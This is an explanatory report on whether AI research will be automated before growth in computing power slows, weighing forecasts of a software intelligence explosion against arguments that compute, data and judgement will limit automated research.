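# Whether AI Research Will Be Automated Before Growth in Computing Power Slows

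## The two trends and the question of which comes first

Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude by running text, code, images and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a model, a program that can answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks by itself. Developers have made models more capable partly by using more computing power to build them, and the amount used for the leading models has grown several-fold a year. Many analysts expect that growth to slow because chips, electricity and money are all limited.

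Meanwhile the same companies are handing more of their research to AI systems. AISI's *Technical primer*, an introduction to the subject from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes AI agents (systems that work through many steps without a person directing each one) that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AI systems might one day do all of the research that produces their successors. Analysts disagree about whether that will happen before growth in computing power slows. They also disagree about whether automated research would make limits on computing power matter less or be subject to the same limits.

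### Compute and its three uses

"Compute" is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. Analysts measure it in chips or in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which analysts write as a power of ten and compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would need about 3,000 years to complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. A cluster of 30,000 such chips, if all were kept busy, would finish in under six weeks.

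Companies use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into producing models that people will use, such as the released version of GPT-5. A training run at or near the largest scale of its time is a frontier run. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas. For example, a team might test a stricter filter on web text by training two small models, one with the stricter filter and one without, and comparing their scores. Experiment compute also includes "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for a final training run. Inference compute goes into running a finished model, for example when ChatGPT answers a question.

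Inference also includes a company's own use of its models, so an automated researcher needs inference compute to read, reason and write code, as well as experiment compute to test its ideas. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, has separate budget entries for these two uses and for generating training data, training runs and serving customers. Much of the hardware can do any of these jobs, so a company that uses more chips for experiments has fewer left for its customers and its next model.

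Confusing the categories can reverse a conclusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, argued that OpenAI used less training compute on GPT-5 than on the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 overall, because spending on experiments had grown. Looking only at the final runs would have suggested that compute was falling. The unit of measurement also matters. Final training runs keep chips busy more consistently than experiments do, according to Epoch AI, so the same amount of money may buy fewer operations when spent on experiments.

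### Software progress and effective compute

AI models improve through both more computation and software progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the latter as improvements to algorithms, data quality and training techniques that let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Many writers call this "algorithmic progress", although better data may account for much of it.

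A comparison of two OpenAI models shows the effect. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than the much older GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, even though both models took the same amount of training compute. Everything that separates their scores came from better methods and data. An older case is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed about 3% of the compute that had gone into BERT. (The saving was available only because someone had already paid to train BERT.)

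To put hardware and software on one scale, researchers ask how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new result. If the old methods need three times as much compute to reach the same capability, the new methods have a compute efficiency gain of 3. Effective compute is then

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{compute efficiency gain}.$$

Suppose a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP. It then makes its software three times as efficient and trains the next model with $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The new model should be as capable as one trained with $12 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on the old software. Physical compute grew 4x and software efficiency grew 3x, so effective compute grew 12x. Because the two factors multiply, a larger gain in one can in principle make up for a smaller gain in the other.

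This arithmetic assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI points to the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. If many innovations behave like this, part of what analysts record as software progress comes from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and that part would fade if compute stopped growing so quickly. The evidence is thin, since the experiments went no higher than $10^{18}$ FLOP, far below the compute used in a frontier training run. Even so, analysts can't simply assume that hardware and software progress are independent and that one would continue at full speed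 if the other slowed.

### What AI researchers do, and the stages of automation

In a hypothetical but ordinary AI research project, a researcher suspects that adding worked solutions to mathematics problems to the training data will make a model better at planning. She reads what others have tried, picks a model small enough to train in a day, and decides which comparisons to make. She writes the code, finds and fixes a bug, starts the runs, and checks in the evening that none has crashed. The next day she plots the results and tries to work out whether a small improvement is real or noise. She presents them to her team, and a manager decides whether to allocate chips to a larger test. If the idea works in several such tests, it goes into the next frontier training run, which engineers watch closely because a failure would be expensive.

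*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides these tasks between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write and debug the code, monitor the runs, look for efficiency gains and build datasets. The report also ranks the work roughly by how hard it seems to automate, from software and hardware engineering, the easiest, through conducting experiments and then generating ideas, to strategy and leadership.

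*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of AI research is programming, and that AI systems good at software engineering can therefore take over a large share of it. This is plausible as a claim about working hours, but it is weaker evidence about how much faster research would go. Suppose a researcher spends four days of a five-day week on tasks that an AI system can do almost instantly, and the fifth on decisions that only she can make. Automating those tasks cuts her week's work to one day, a fivefold gain, and further improvement in the AI's coding will not cut it more. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which states that the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Waiting for experiments imposes the same kind of limit. If an experiment takes three days on the available chips, faster coding will not shorten it.

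It helps to separate three stages of automation.

In the assistance stage, people do the research and use AI systems as tools, for example to write a function or find a bug. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that for years researchers have used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

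Partial automation means that AI systems do many research tasks while people still set directions and do the rest. The AI company Anthropic counts its model Claude as "leading" a piece of work when Claude can complete most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. Partial automation ranges from agents running routine experiments to a few people choosing goals for thousands of agents.

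AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do every task in it at least as well as the human staff, including choosing what to work on. No company has publicly shown such a system. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

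Other writers draw these lines in different places. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a preprint by scientists in China that sets out five levels, from development led mostly by people to systems that improve their own way of improving. The popular term "recursive self-improvement" is even looser. According to CityNews, some companies use it for any contribution AI makes to better models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job autonomously. It began years ago under the broad meaning but has not happened under the narrow one. What AI systems can do may also differ from what companies let them do. AISI defines the full form as a process that needs no human intervention, and a company could have systems capable of that but still choose to keep people in charge.

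There may also be no clear date on which AI research becomes automated, because companies hand over tasks one at a time. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which people keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI systems cannot yet do. The share of the old tasks that AI can perform would then approach 100%, but human researchers would remain essential.

### What it would mean for automation to come first

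A compute slowdown is a lasting fall in the growth rate of compute, though the amount of compute still rises. For example, a company with 100,000 chips might quadruple its stock in each of two years, reaching 400,000 and then 1.6 million, but grow it only 1.5x in the third year, to 2.4 million. This is a severe slowdown, yet the company added 800,000 chips in the third year, twice as many as it owned at the end of the first. Its researchers can run more experiments than ever, but their compute no longer quadruples each year.

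"First" can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, full automation comes first if it arrives before the growth rate of compute begins to fall. On a looser reading, it comes first if it arrives before the slowdown in compute has slowed AI progress much. If the growth rate drops in year five and full automation arrives in year seven, automation comes second on the strict reading but may still come first on the looser one, because compute would keep rising and software would keep improving during those two years. The looser reading is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to apply because it requires some idea of how fast progress would have been without the slowdown.

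The question is whether AI systems will be able to do every AI research task at least as well as the human staff before a lasting slowdown in compute growth has held progress back much, and whether their research could keep progress going afterwards. It has three parts.

One part of the question is when compute growth will slow and when full automation will arrive. Forecasters cannot estimate these dates independently, because each trend can affect the other. Slower compute growth would leave researchers with smaller training runs and fewer experiments than they would otherwise have, which could delay automation. Partial automation could bring full automation sooner by speeding up software progress, or delay the compute slowdown by earning money to buy more chips.

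Another part of the question is whether automated research would still need growing compute. Much of the debate is about a feedback loop, hoped for or feared, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software yields smarter or more numerous AI researchers, and those improve the software again. If the loop kept accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, there would be a software intelligence explosion, and a compute slowdown would hardly matter. Toner and colleagues also describe a version in which AI systems take over more and more of the research, but the results are too small for the compute and other inputs used to drive further gains. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot keep improving itself unless it can also improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

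The remaining question is how large a research speedup would make up for the lost growth in compute. The research speedup is how many times faster software progresses with help from AI than without it. In the earlier example, compute grew 4x and software improved 3x in twelve months, for a total of 12x. If compute grows only 2x in that time, software has to improve 6x to keep the total at 12x. At its old pace, software would take between nineteen and twenty months to improve 6x. Doing so in twelve months requires a research speedup of about 1.6.

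Evidence has done little to narrow this disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that participants on both sides could explain away facts that didn't fit their views. For example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other could blame the software tools around the model.

There are three main views. Some people expect full automation to arrive before a compute slowdown does much harm, and expect automated researchers to find enough software improvements to make limits on compute matter less. Others think compute sets the pace of AI research no matter who does it, because even excellent automated researchers would have to wait for experiments and large training runs. A third group focuses on partial automation, which they expect to bring in enough revenue and investment to keep compute growing for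 longer than it otherwise would.

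## The view that automation arrives first and makes compute limits matter less

People who expect automation to come first usually accept that growth in compute will slow. Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies will keep increasing their compute several-fold a year until at least 2028.
2. By the time that growth slows, AI systems will be able to do all of AI research, or nearly all of it.
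3. The chips that companies own by then will be able to run a research workforce far larger than today's human one.
4. That workforce will speed up software progress enough to make up for the slower growth in compute.

If all four premises are true, effective compute will keep growing at its present pace or faster even though physical compute does not.

### Who defends which premise

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an early version of the whole argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Compute and algorithmic efficiency were each improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, so together they multiplied effective compute by about ten each year. Based on these trends and the gains from turning chatbots into agents, he judged it "strikingly plausible" that companies would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost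 all cognitive work at least as well as people, by 2027. In a later chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that companies could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, who would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

Benjamin Todd is more cautious. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he wrote for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours and updated in October 2026, he is most confident about compute. He expects companies to at least triple the compute available for training each year until 2028 and to run into shortages of chips and electricity soon afterwards. He puts "very roughly" 40% on AI that transforms the economy or science within the next few years, 30% on a slower path to the same result before 2036, and 30% on everything else. He says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

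In *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He doesn't argue that such a system could make up for slower growth in compute.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, begin where Clark's argument ends. They ask what would happen if AI systems could do every research task but the stock of chips stayed fixed, and conclude that software progress would probably speed up, and could plausibly keep speeding up. They do not forecast when AI systems will be able to do every research task.

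The broadest support comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the academic AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They say AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, "and possibly all of it". They are much less certain about what would follow, and call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Because Clark, Eth and Davidson are also authors, the paper does not independently confirm their earlier work.

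### Why AI research might go before other work

All of these writers think AI systems could automate AI research while still poor at many other jobs. One reason is that the work happens on computers. Automating biology might require robots and years of laboratory work, but Aschenbrenner points out that people who research AI can read papers, write code, run experiments and interpret results on a computer.

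He also thinks the job is simpler than its reputation suggests. His example is the residual connection, one of the most important ideas in deep learning, which adds a layer's input back to its output. In his notation, researchers replaced $f(x)$ with $f(x) + x$. This is reasonable evidence that such ideas are easy to implement, but weaker evidence that they are easy to find, because a researcher has to pick the useful change from many equally simple ones that do nothing.

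Another reason is that the results of AI research can often be scored. An agent can change a training program, run it, and see within hours whether the model learned faster. Developers can also train the agent by rewarding the attempts that scored well. Chan and colleagues note that feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive. They also expect a data shortage, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. The shortage matters less for work that a computer can check, because models can learn from their own successful attempts.

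AI companies are also unusually well placed to automate AI research. They have detailed records of how their staff work, and they don't need outside approval to use a new tool. The first company to succeed would gain a large advantage over its competitors. In *The Case for AGI by 2030*, a recording of the 2025 edition of his article, Todd infers that AI agents may be doing AI research before they are reliable enough for most other remote jobs. If he is right, the slow spread of AI through ordinary offices is weak evidence about how close automated research is.

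These reasons apply best to engineering. Clark thinks today's systems can automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He says it is unclear how much of research they can do, and he doubts they can yet invent radically new ideas. He still expects them to push the field forward, though more slowly, because most progress comes from a routine loop in which researchers take a system that works, scale up its data or compute, fix what breaks, and scale up again.

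That description supports the case for automation, but it also creates a problem for the rest of the argument. The loop begins with scaling up, which requires more compute. If most progress comes this way, automated researchers could take over the loop and still make slower progress once growth in compute slows.

### Why the order matters

The date of automation matters because growth would slow in the same inputs that make AI systems capable enough to automate research. 80,000 Hours describes the next few years as a race in which AI systems have to earn enough money to pay for the next round of training before it becomes unaffordable, and start contributing to research before companies run out of people to hire. Todd thinks the outcome will be clear around 2028 to 2032.

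If AI systems are just short of automating AI research when compute growth slows, slower growth in training runs and experiments will hold them back. Todd adds that the supply of human researchers may tighten at about the same time. He estimates that if compute grew only about 50% a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If workforce growth also slowed sharply, it might take five to seven.

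If growth slows just before AI research is automated, the resulting delay can be long. According to Todd's historical figures, training compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 12x. If AI systems need 12x more effective compute before they can do all of AI research, they get there in one year at these rates. If both rates have already fallen to 1.5x, effective compute grows only 2.25x a year, and the same step takes about three years.

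In his 2025 recording, Todd says that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by only 50% a year instead of threefold, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. The 14-year figure is right only if 50% is the combined growth of both. If each grew by 50%, the leap would take about seven years, which is much closer to his newer estimates.

If automation comes early, the companies will have just finished the largest expansion of compute in their history, and they will keep those chips when growth slows. They can use chips bought for training and for customers to run automated researchers and their experiments. Some growth in compute may also continue. Eth and Davidson expect hardware to keep increasing, and hold it constant only to isolate the effect of software.

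Todd expects compute growth to slow gradually, however, so the deadline is not sharp. In his middle scenario, AI systems that are close to automating coding by 2029 probably still automate it in the early 2030s. If automation came late in this way, progress would be slower for several years, but research might still speed up afterward.

### How a larger workforce could replace growth in compute

An automated workforce would be very large by almost any estimate. Chan and colleagues calculate that the compute of a single leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that these companies employ. But the automated researchers would all share the same chips for their experiments. Aschenbrenner raises this objection to his own argument, imagining millions of automated researchers waiting for their jobs to finish, and calls it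 probably the most important bottleneck.

Leopold Aschenbrenner concedes in Situational Awareness that a million times more research effort will not make progress a million times faster. He claims only that automated researchers could use experiment compute about ten times as effectively as people do, which would make progress about ten times as fast. He gives several reasons.

The first argument is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments and extrapolate the results. As frontier training runs grow, the experiments that count as small grow too. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to rise about 100,000-fold in four years, enough for a company to repeat a GPT-4-level training run about 100,000 times in one year on its main cluster.

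Automated researchers could also waste less compute. A thousand of them might spend the equivalent of a month checking one experiment before it started. Aschenbrenner says colleagues at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and skipping uninformative experiments would cut the compute used on most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. This is an informal estimate from a few insiders, but the savings would not require any new scientific discovery.

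Better judgement about which experiments to run would save more compute. He describes an intern at a leading company who kept proposing experiments that a senior researcher said were unnecessary because the results were already predictable. An AI system that had studied every experiment in the company's history might predict far more results than any person could.

His remaining reason is that software improvements free up compute for further research. If the automated researchers find a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, they can run ten times as many experiments on models of the same capability. Chan and colleagues describe an important exception, which is that experiments may have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs to be informative. In that case, a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for both by the same factor, but the company uses the saving to train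 a more capable frontier model, and improving that model takes larger experiments. The number of useful experiments would not rise. They say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way.

Aschenbrenner also repeats an objection from his friend James Bradbury, which he calls perhaps the most compelling he has heard. Bradbury asks why, if extra research effort is so valuable, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. The comparison is imperfect, since academics lack the companies' private knowledge as well as their chips. But academia does have abundant research labour and little compute, and it has not produced the results that Aschenbrenner expects from automated researchers.

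Time is a separate limit because a frontier training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten it. Eth and Davidson think more efficient training could gradually shorten these runs. Companies could also repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### The modest claim and the strong claim

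Writers who hold this view make two claims, and evidence for one does not always support the other. The weaker claim is that automated research would offset a compute slowdown, so AI progress would continue at roughly its present pace. The stronger claim is that software improvements alone would accelerate progress, causing a software intelligence explosion.

The modest claim requires a much smaller research speedup. In the example where effective compute grows 12x a year, software contributes a factor of 3. Even if compute stopped growing, a research speedup of about 2.3x would maintain that 12x growth. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup would multiply effective compute by about 100,000 in a year. Someone who expects only a quarter of his speedup could still accept the modest claim.

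The offset also has to last, and software improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A sudden increase in the workforce might therefore produce a burst of progress that then fades, so Eth and Davidson treat the initial jump in speed separately from what comes after it. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, r, which they think are probably high enough. If r is below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow again. Continued growth in compute, even at a reduced rate, would help keep up the pace by adding researchers and experiments each year.

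Todd's main argument depends only on the modest claim. He says that AI could overcome the bottlenecks and allow progress "to continue or even accelerate", and that three to five years of progress in under one year is possible. Clark makes neither claim in any detail. Aschenbrenner makes the strong claim most confidently. Eth and Davidson conclude it from their model, which they warn is greatly simplified. Chan and colleagues say only that a software intelligence explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, and that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to start one.

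None of them claims that progress would accelerate forever. Aschenbrenner writes that the process can't sustain itself indefinitely, and Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. The equations in some models do imply infinite progress in a finite time, but Chan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the equations stop working at extreme values. Holders of the strong claim and their critics disagree about how much progress would come before those limits.

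### The premises that carry the most weight

Aschenbrenner expects a million-fold increase in research effort to yield only a tenfold speedup, so his conclusion would probably not change much if his estimate of the number of automated researchers were off by a factor of ten.

Whether automation is complete matters far more. Aschenbrenner accepts that if AI systems do 70% of the work, the remaining 30% soon limits overall progress. He guesses that the hardest parts of the job would delay full automation by only a couple of years. That delay would matter little if fast compute growth still lay ahead, but it could become much longer if it ran into the slowdown. In setting out the best case against his own view, Todd says one could argue that the hardest part to automate is research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. He replies that AI systems are completing longer and longer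 tasks, which require more understanding of context. But research taste offers few quick, checkable answers to train on, so progress on coding tests is a poor guide to when AI systems will master it.

The other crucial premise is that more research labour can replace growing compute. Most of the support for this premise comes from records of how quickly software improved as the number of researchers grew. Compute was also growing rapidly in those years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from, or depended on, the extra compute. If so, the estimates of r would be too high for the period the argument is about, when compute grows slowly.

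## The view that compute sets the pace even for automated research

Other analysts attribute more of the AI progress over the same years to compute. They accept that AI systems will take over much of AI research, and some expect this soon. But they think a company that gained a million automated researchers and no new chips would soon have a long queue of untested ideas.

People who hold this view make three claims, which can be accepted or rejected separately. First, testing an idea takes much more compute than coming up with it, so additional researchers would wait for the same chips. Second, AI software has improved quickly while compute was growing quickly, and may have depended on that growth. Third, adding workers does little to speed up some steps, such as long training runs, collecting real-world data, and judging which directions are worth pursuing.

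### More researchers for the same chips

Researchers can rarely tell whether a change to a model will help until they test it, which takes compute. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and its staff come up with 300 ideas, so they test the 100 most promising. If AI systems raise the number of ideas to 300,000, the company still runs 100 tests, but progress speeds up because it can choose and design them much more carefully. Once the tests are about as good as they can be, adding another million researchers would barely speed up progress any further.

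Sceptics argue that progress would not continue at the new, higher speed without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that is mostly critical of the sceptics, explains their reasoning. Improvements get harder to find, so each further gain takes more experiments than the last. A company with a growing stock of chips can run the extra experiments, but with a fixed stock, the same 100 experiments a week yield less and less.

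This rising cost is central to the technology writer Ramez Naam's argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, Naam argues that each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that accelerating progress would take exponentially more compute and money. The same post describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last.

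Economists call two inputs gross complements when a large surplus of one is of little use without more of the other, as with bakers and ovens. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain that if research labour and compute are complements in this sense, progress would eventually stall for lack of compute even if AI systems kept adding research labour. They don't think it is obvious that the two are complements. Extra labour might replace some experiments, as Aschenbrenner also argues, and if it could do so without limit, a fixed stock of chips would not stop the feedback loop of AI improving AI.

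Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the two inputs are probably complements. They argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that software progress needs data from experiments as well as hard thinking. Better software could therefore accelerate progress only until compute ran short. Getting more chips would then require physical work. AI systems could speed that up too, but only if companies throughout the chip industry, and probably their suppliers, were already using them.

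Erdil and Barnett's evidence is indirect. They know of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other in AI research, so they borrow a figure from American manufacturing. Forethought objects that factories are a poor guide, because a washing-machine maker has no equivalent of an AI researcher's small, cheap experiments. Erdil and Barnett also note that researchers have automated parts of their own work for years, with software libraries, labour-saving laboratory equipment and lately AI coding tools, without a dramatic acceleration in science. This suggests that the parts of research still done by people hold back the rest. They acknowledge that this is weaker evidence about compute, because it concerns how research tasks depend on one another, not how research as a whole depends on experiments.

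### Software progress and compute rose together

In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil and Anson Ho estimated the returns to research effort in several kinds of software. They found returns high enough that a software intelligence explosion seemed possible, but didn't regard this as strong evidence that one would happen, because hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates. Faster hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms, some of which make software more efficient. If much of software progress comes about this way, it will be harder to achieve when hardware stops improving so quickly.

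The researchers' best data come from the chess program Stockfish, where they measured development effort by counting the tests of developers' proposed changes. Each test takes computing time as well as an idea, so the data can't show what would happen if ideas became plentiful but computing time did not.

Erdil and Barnett also compare different areas of software. AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They infer that experiments are at least important for software progress, but say they can't tell from this how far research effort could replace experiments.

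Investment in AI and the number of talented people working on it also grew quickly over these years, and they might have produced rapid software progress even with fewer chips. Suppose that every year a company's staff doubles, its chips quadruple, and its software becomes three times as efficient. The company's records would be consistent with either the staff or the chips having caused the software gains. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for a year in which the number of researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips hardly grows, and no company has had such a year.

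The AI safety nonprofit METR studied Anthropic's research with extensive access to the company. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR found that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Some sceptics replied that the improvement seemed to come from Anthropic's spending on compute, which was growing even faster.

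These claims don't necessarily conflict. A company's spending on compute also pays for experiments and for running the models that do research, so it could speed up progress even if training compute grows no faster. Anthropic withheld much of the data from the public version of the report, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each factor contributed.

### Steps that more workers do not shorten

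A company with plenty of chips would still face delays. Automated researchers might design the next model in an afternoon but then wait months for its training run to finish.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that data may take longer to obtain. AI research draws on many skills that people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in researchers' heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has carried out. Reed thinks even a model that learned much more efficiently would be stuck, because the data it needed would not exist.

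As an example, he imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera, narrating the job, and helping the AI whenever it had trouble. He suspects that collecting enough recordings would take months, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that developers would need more time to learn how to use the new kind of data. Delays like these could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

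Peter McIntyre already sees a shortage of experts. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments in which AI models attempt tasks and receive scores. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the material a model reads. Designing the tasks requires specialists in breaking into systems, and McIntyre says the number of good ones to hire is limited, though that could change.

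Tom Davidson, who wrote the paper with Eth, is more optimistic. He argues that much more efficient learning must be possible, because a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than the AI systems in Waymo's self-driving cars needed. He expects automated researchers to find a way to achieve it, and AI companies to buy whatever data they still need. The comparison shows that such learning is possible, but not that anyone will soon discover how to build it into a machine. Teenagers also have about sixteen years of experience of the physical world before their first lesson. Reed thinks automated researchers will be worst at inventing new approaches of this kind.

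The data limit may matter less for AI research than for other work. Transformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as suspecting that models will need vast numbers of expert demonstrations to master each field. But Noahpinion quotes a later argument in which Patel says AI research is like mathematics, where models improved very quickly because they could check their answers and practise thousands of times. Even if he is right, chipmaking could still be short of data, which would limit how quickly automated researchers could get more compute.

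Judgement is another possible limit. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI systems will become central to building their successors but that friction will keep the process from accelerating. He expects more of the work to be repetitive or wasted as companies add agents and compute.

Lambert thinks one source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. His example is autoresearch, a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets agents experiment with ways to lower a model's test loss (its error on data held back from training). Agents can do this well because there is a single number to improve. But people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour and skills, is in getting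 the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which he considers a very different skill from improving one score.

Lambert's argument would apply even if chips were free, so it doesn't show that compute is the limiting factor. It also depends on the abilities of AI systems in early 2026. If agents learn to balance many goals as well as the best researchers do, this source of friction will disappear, but the shortage of chips for experiments could remain.

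### Why coming first might not be enough

If the sceptics are right that compute sets the pace even for automated research, full automation could arrive well before the slowdown and still fail to make up for it. When a company's stock of chips grows more slowly, its compute for experiments usually does too. The automated researchers would run short of compute for experiments just when the company needed more software improvements from them.

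In the earlier example, compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 12x. If growth in compute fell to 1.5x and software progress didn't depend on compute, a research speedup of about 1.9 would be enough to keep effective compute growing 12x a year.

Suppose that software progress depends entirely on growth in compute, which has slowed from two doublings a year to about 0.6. If software slows in the same proportion, its annual gain falls from 3x to about 1.4x, and research would have to speed up by a factor of about 6.5 to restore the old pace. Complete dependence on compute is an extreme assumption, because research labour presumably contributes something too. But even partial dependence would raise the speedup required.

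Early automation would still be valuable. As long as compute keeps growing several-fold a year, automated researchers will be able to run many more experiments each year, and they may run them better than people do. Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho think accelerating growth is likely if companies automate research and also increase the compute that runs their AI systems, but they doubt that software alone could produce it.

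### Sceptics who expect automation late and sceptics who expect it soon

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI systems could do all remote work, and about a 30% chance that they could do it within ten. He doesn't think AI research will be much easier to automate than remote work in general. If he is right, growth in computing power will probably slow before AI research is automated.

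Part of the reason is that research involves much more than reasoning. Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six. The others required abilities such as handling equipment, coordinating with people and managing long projects. They argue that by the time AI systems can do all of that, automating most other jobs will also be feasible. Medical science is not a close match for AI research, since AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples or handle toxic chemicals.

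Erdil and Barnett also think that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work. They estimate that research and development has accounted for only about 20% of US labour productivity growth since 1988, and that the country spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. AI systems that did ordinary jobs could make the economy much larger, and some of the extra output could go into producing chips. On this view, AI would get past the compute limit mainly by helping to produce more compute, and much less by finding better uses for existing chips.

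This is a reasonable account of where the economy as a whole would gain most, but an individual AI company may have different priorities. According to a post reproduced with Naam's essay, Noam Brown said that OpenAI gives its models' ability to do AI research higher priority than making models that sell. A company with those priorities may automate its research first even if other uses would earn more.

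Naam's and Lambert's arguments depend less than Erdil's on when AI research is automated. Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would keep accelerating, and calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Lambert says AI tools are already transforming engineering and research jobs, and in March 2026 he expected at least a year of rapid progress at the leading companies. If an AI system could do all of AI research by 2028, Erdil's forecast would look badly wrong, but Naam could still be right that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

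Naam still expects AI to progress far faster than nearly any other technology. Lambert expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, though he thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

The two sides' estimates can also be closer than their argument suggests. Erdil gives about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion will happen despite limits on compute, and defines such an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. These are different events, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the Forethought note says it is hard to know whether its author disagrees with Epoch AI about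 the overall conclusion.

### What would change their minds

Erdil and Barnett think much depends on how easily research labour can replace experiments. They say a software intelligence explosion would be possible in principle if AI research turned out to be unusual, with main inputs that can replace each other more easily than those in manufacturing. Erdil adds that he is hard to convince while nobody knows how complex a researcher's job is. On timing, he says he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept at least doubling every year for eight years.

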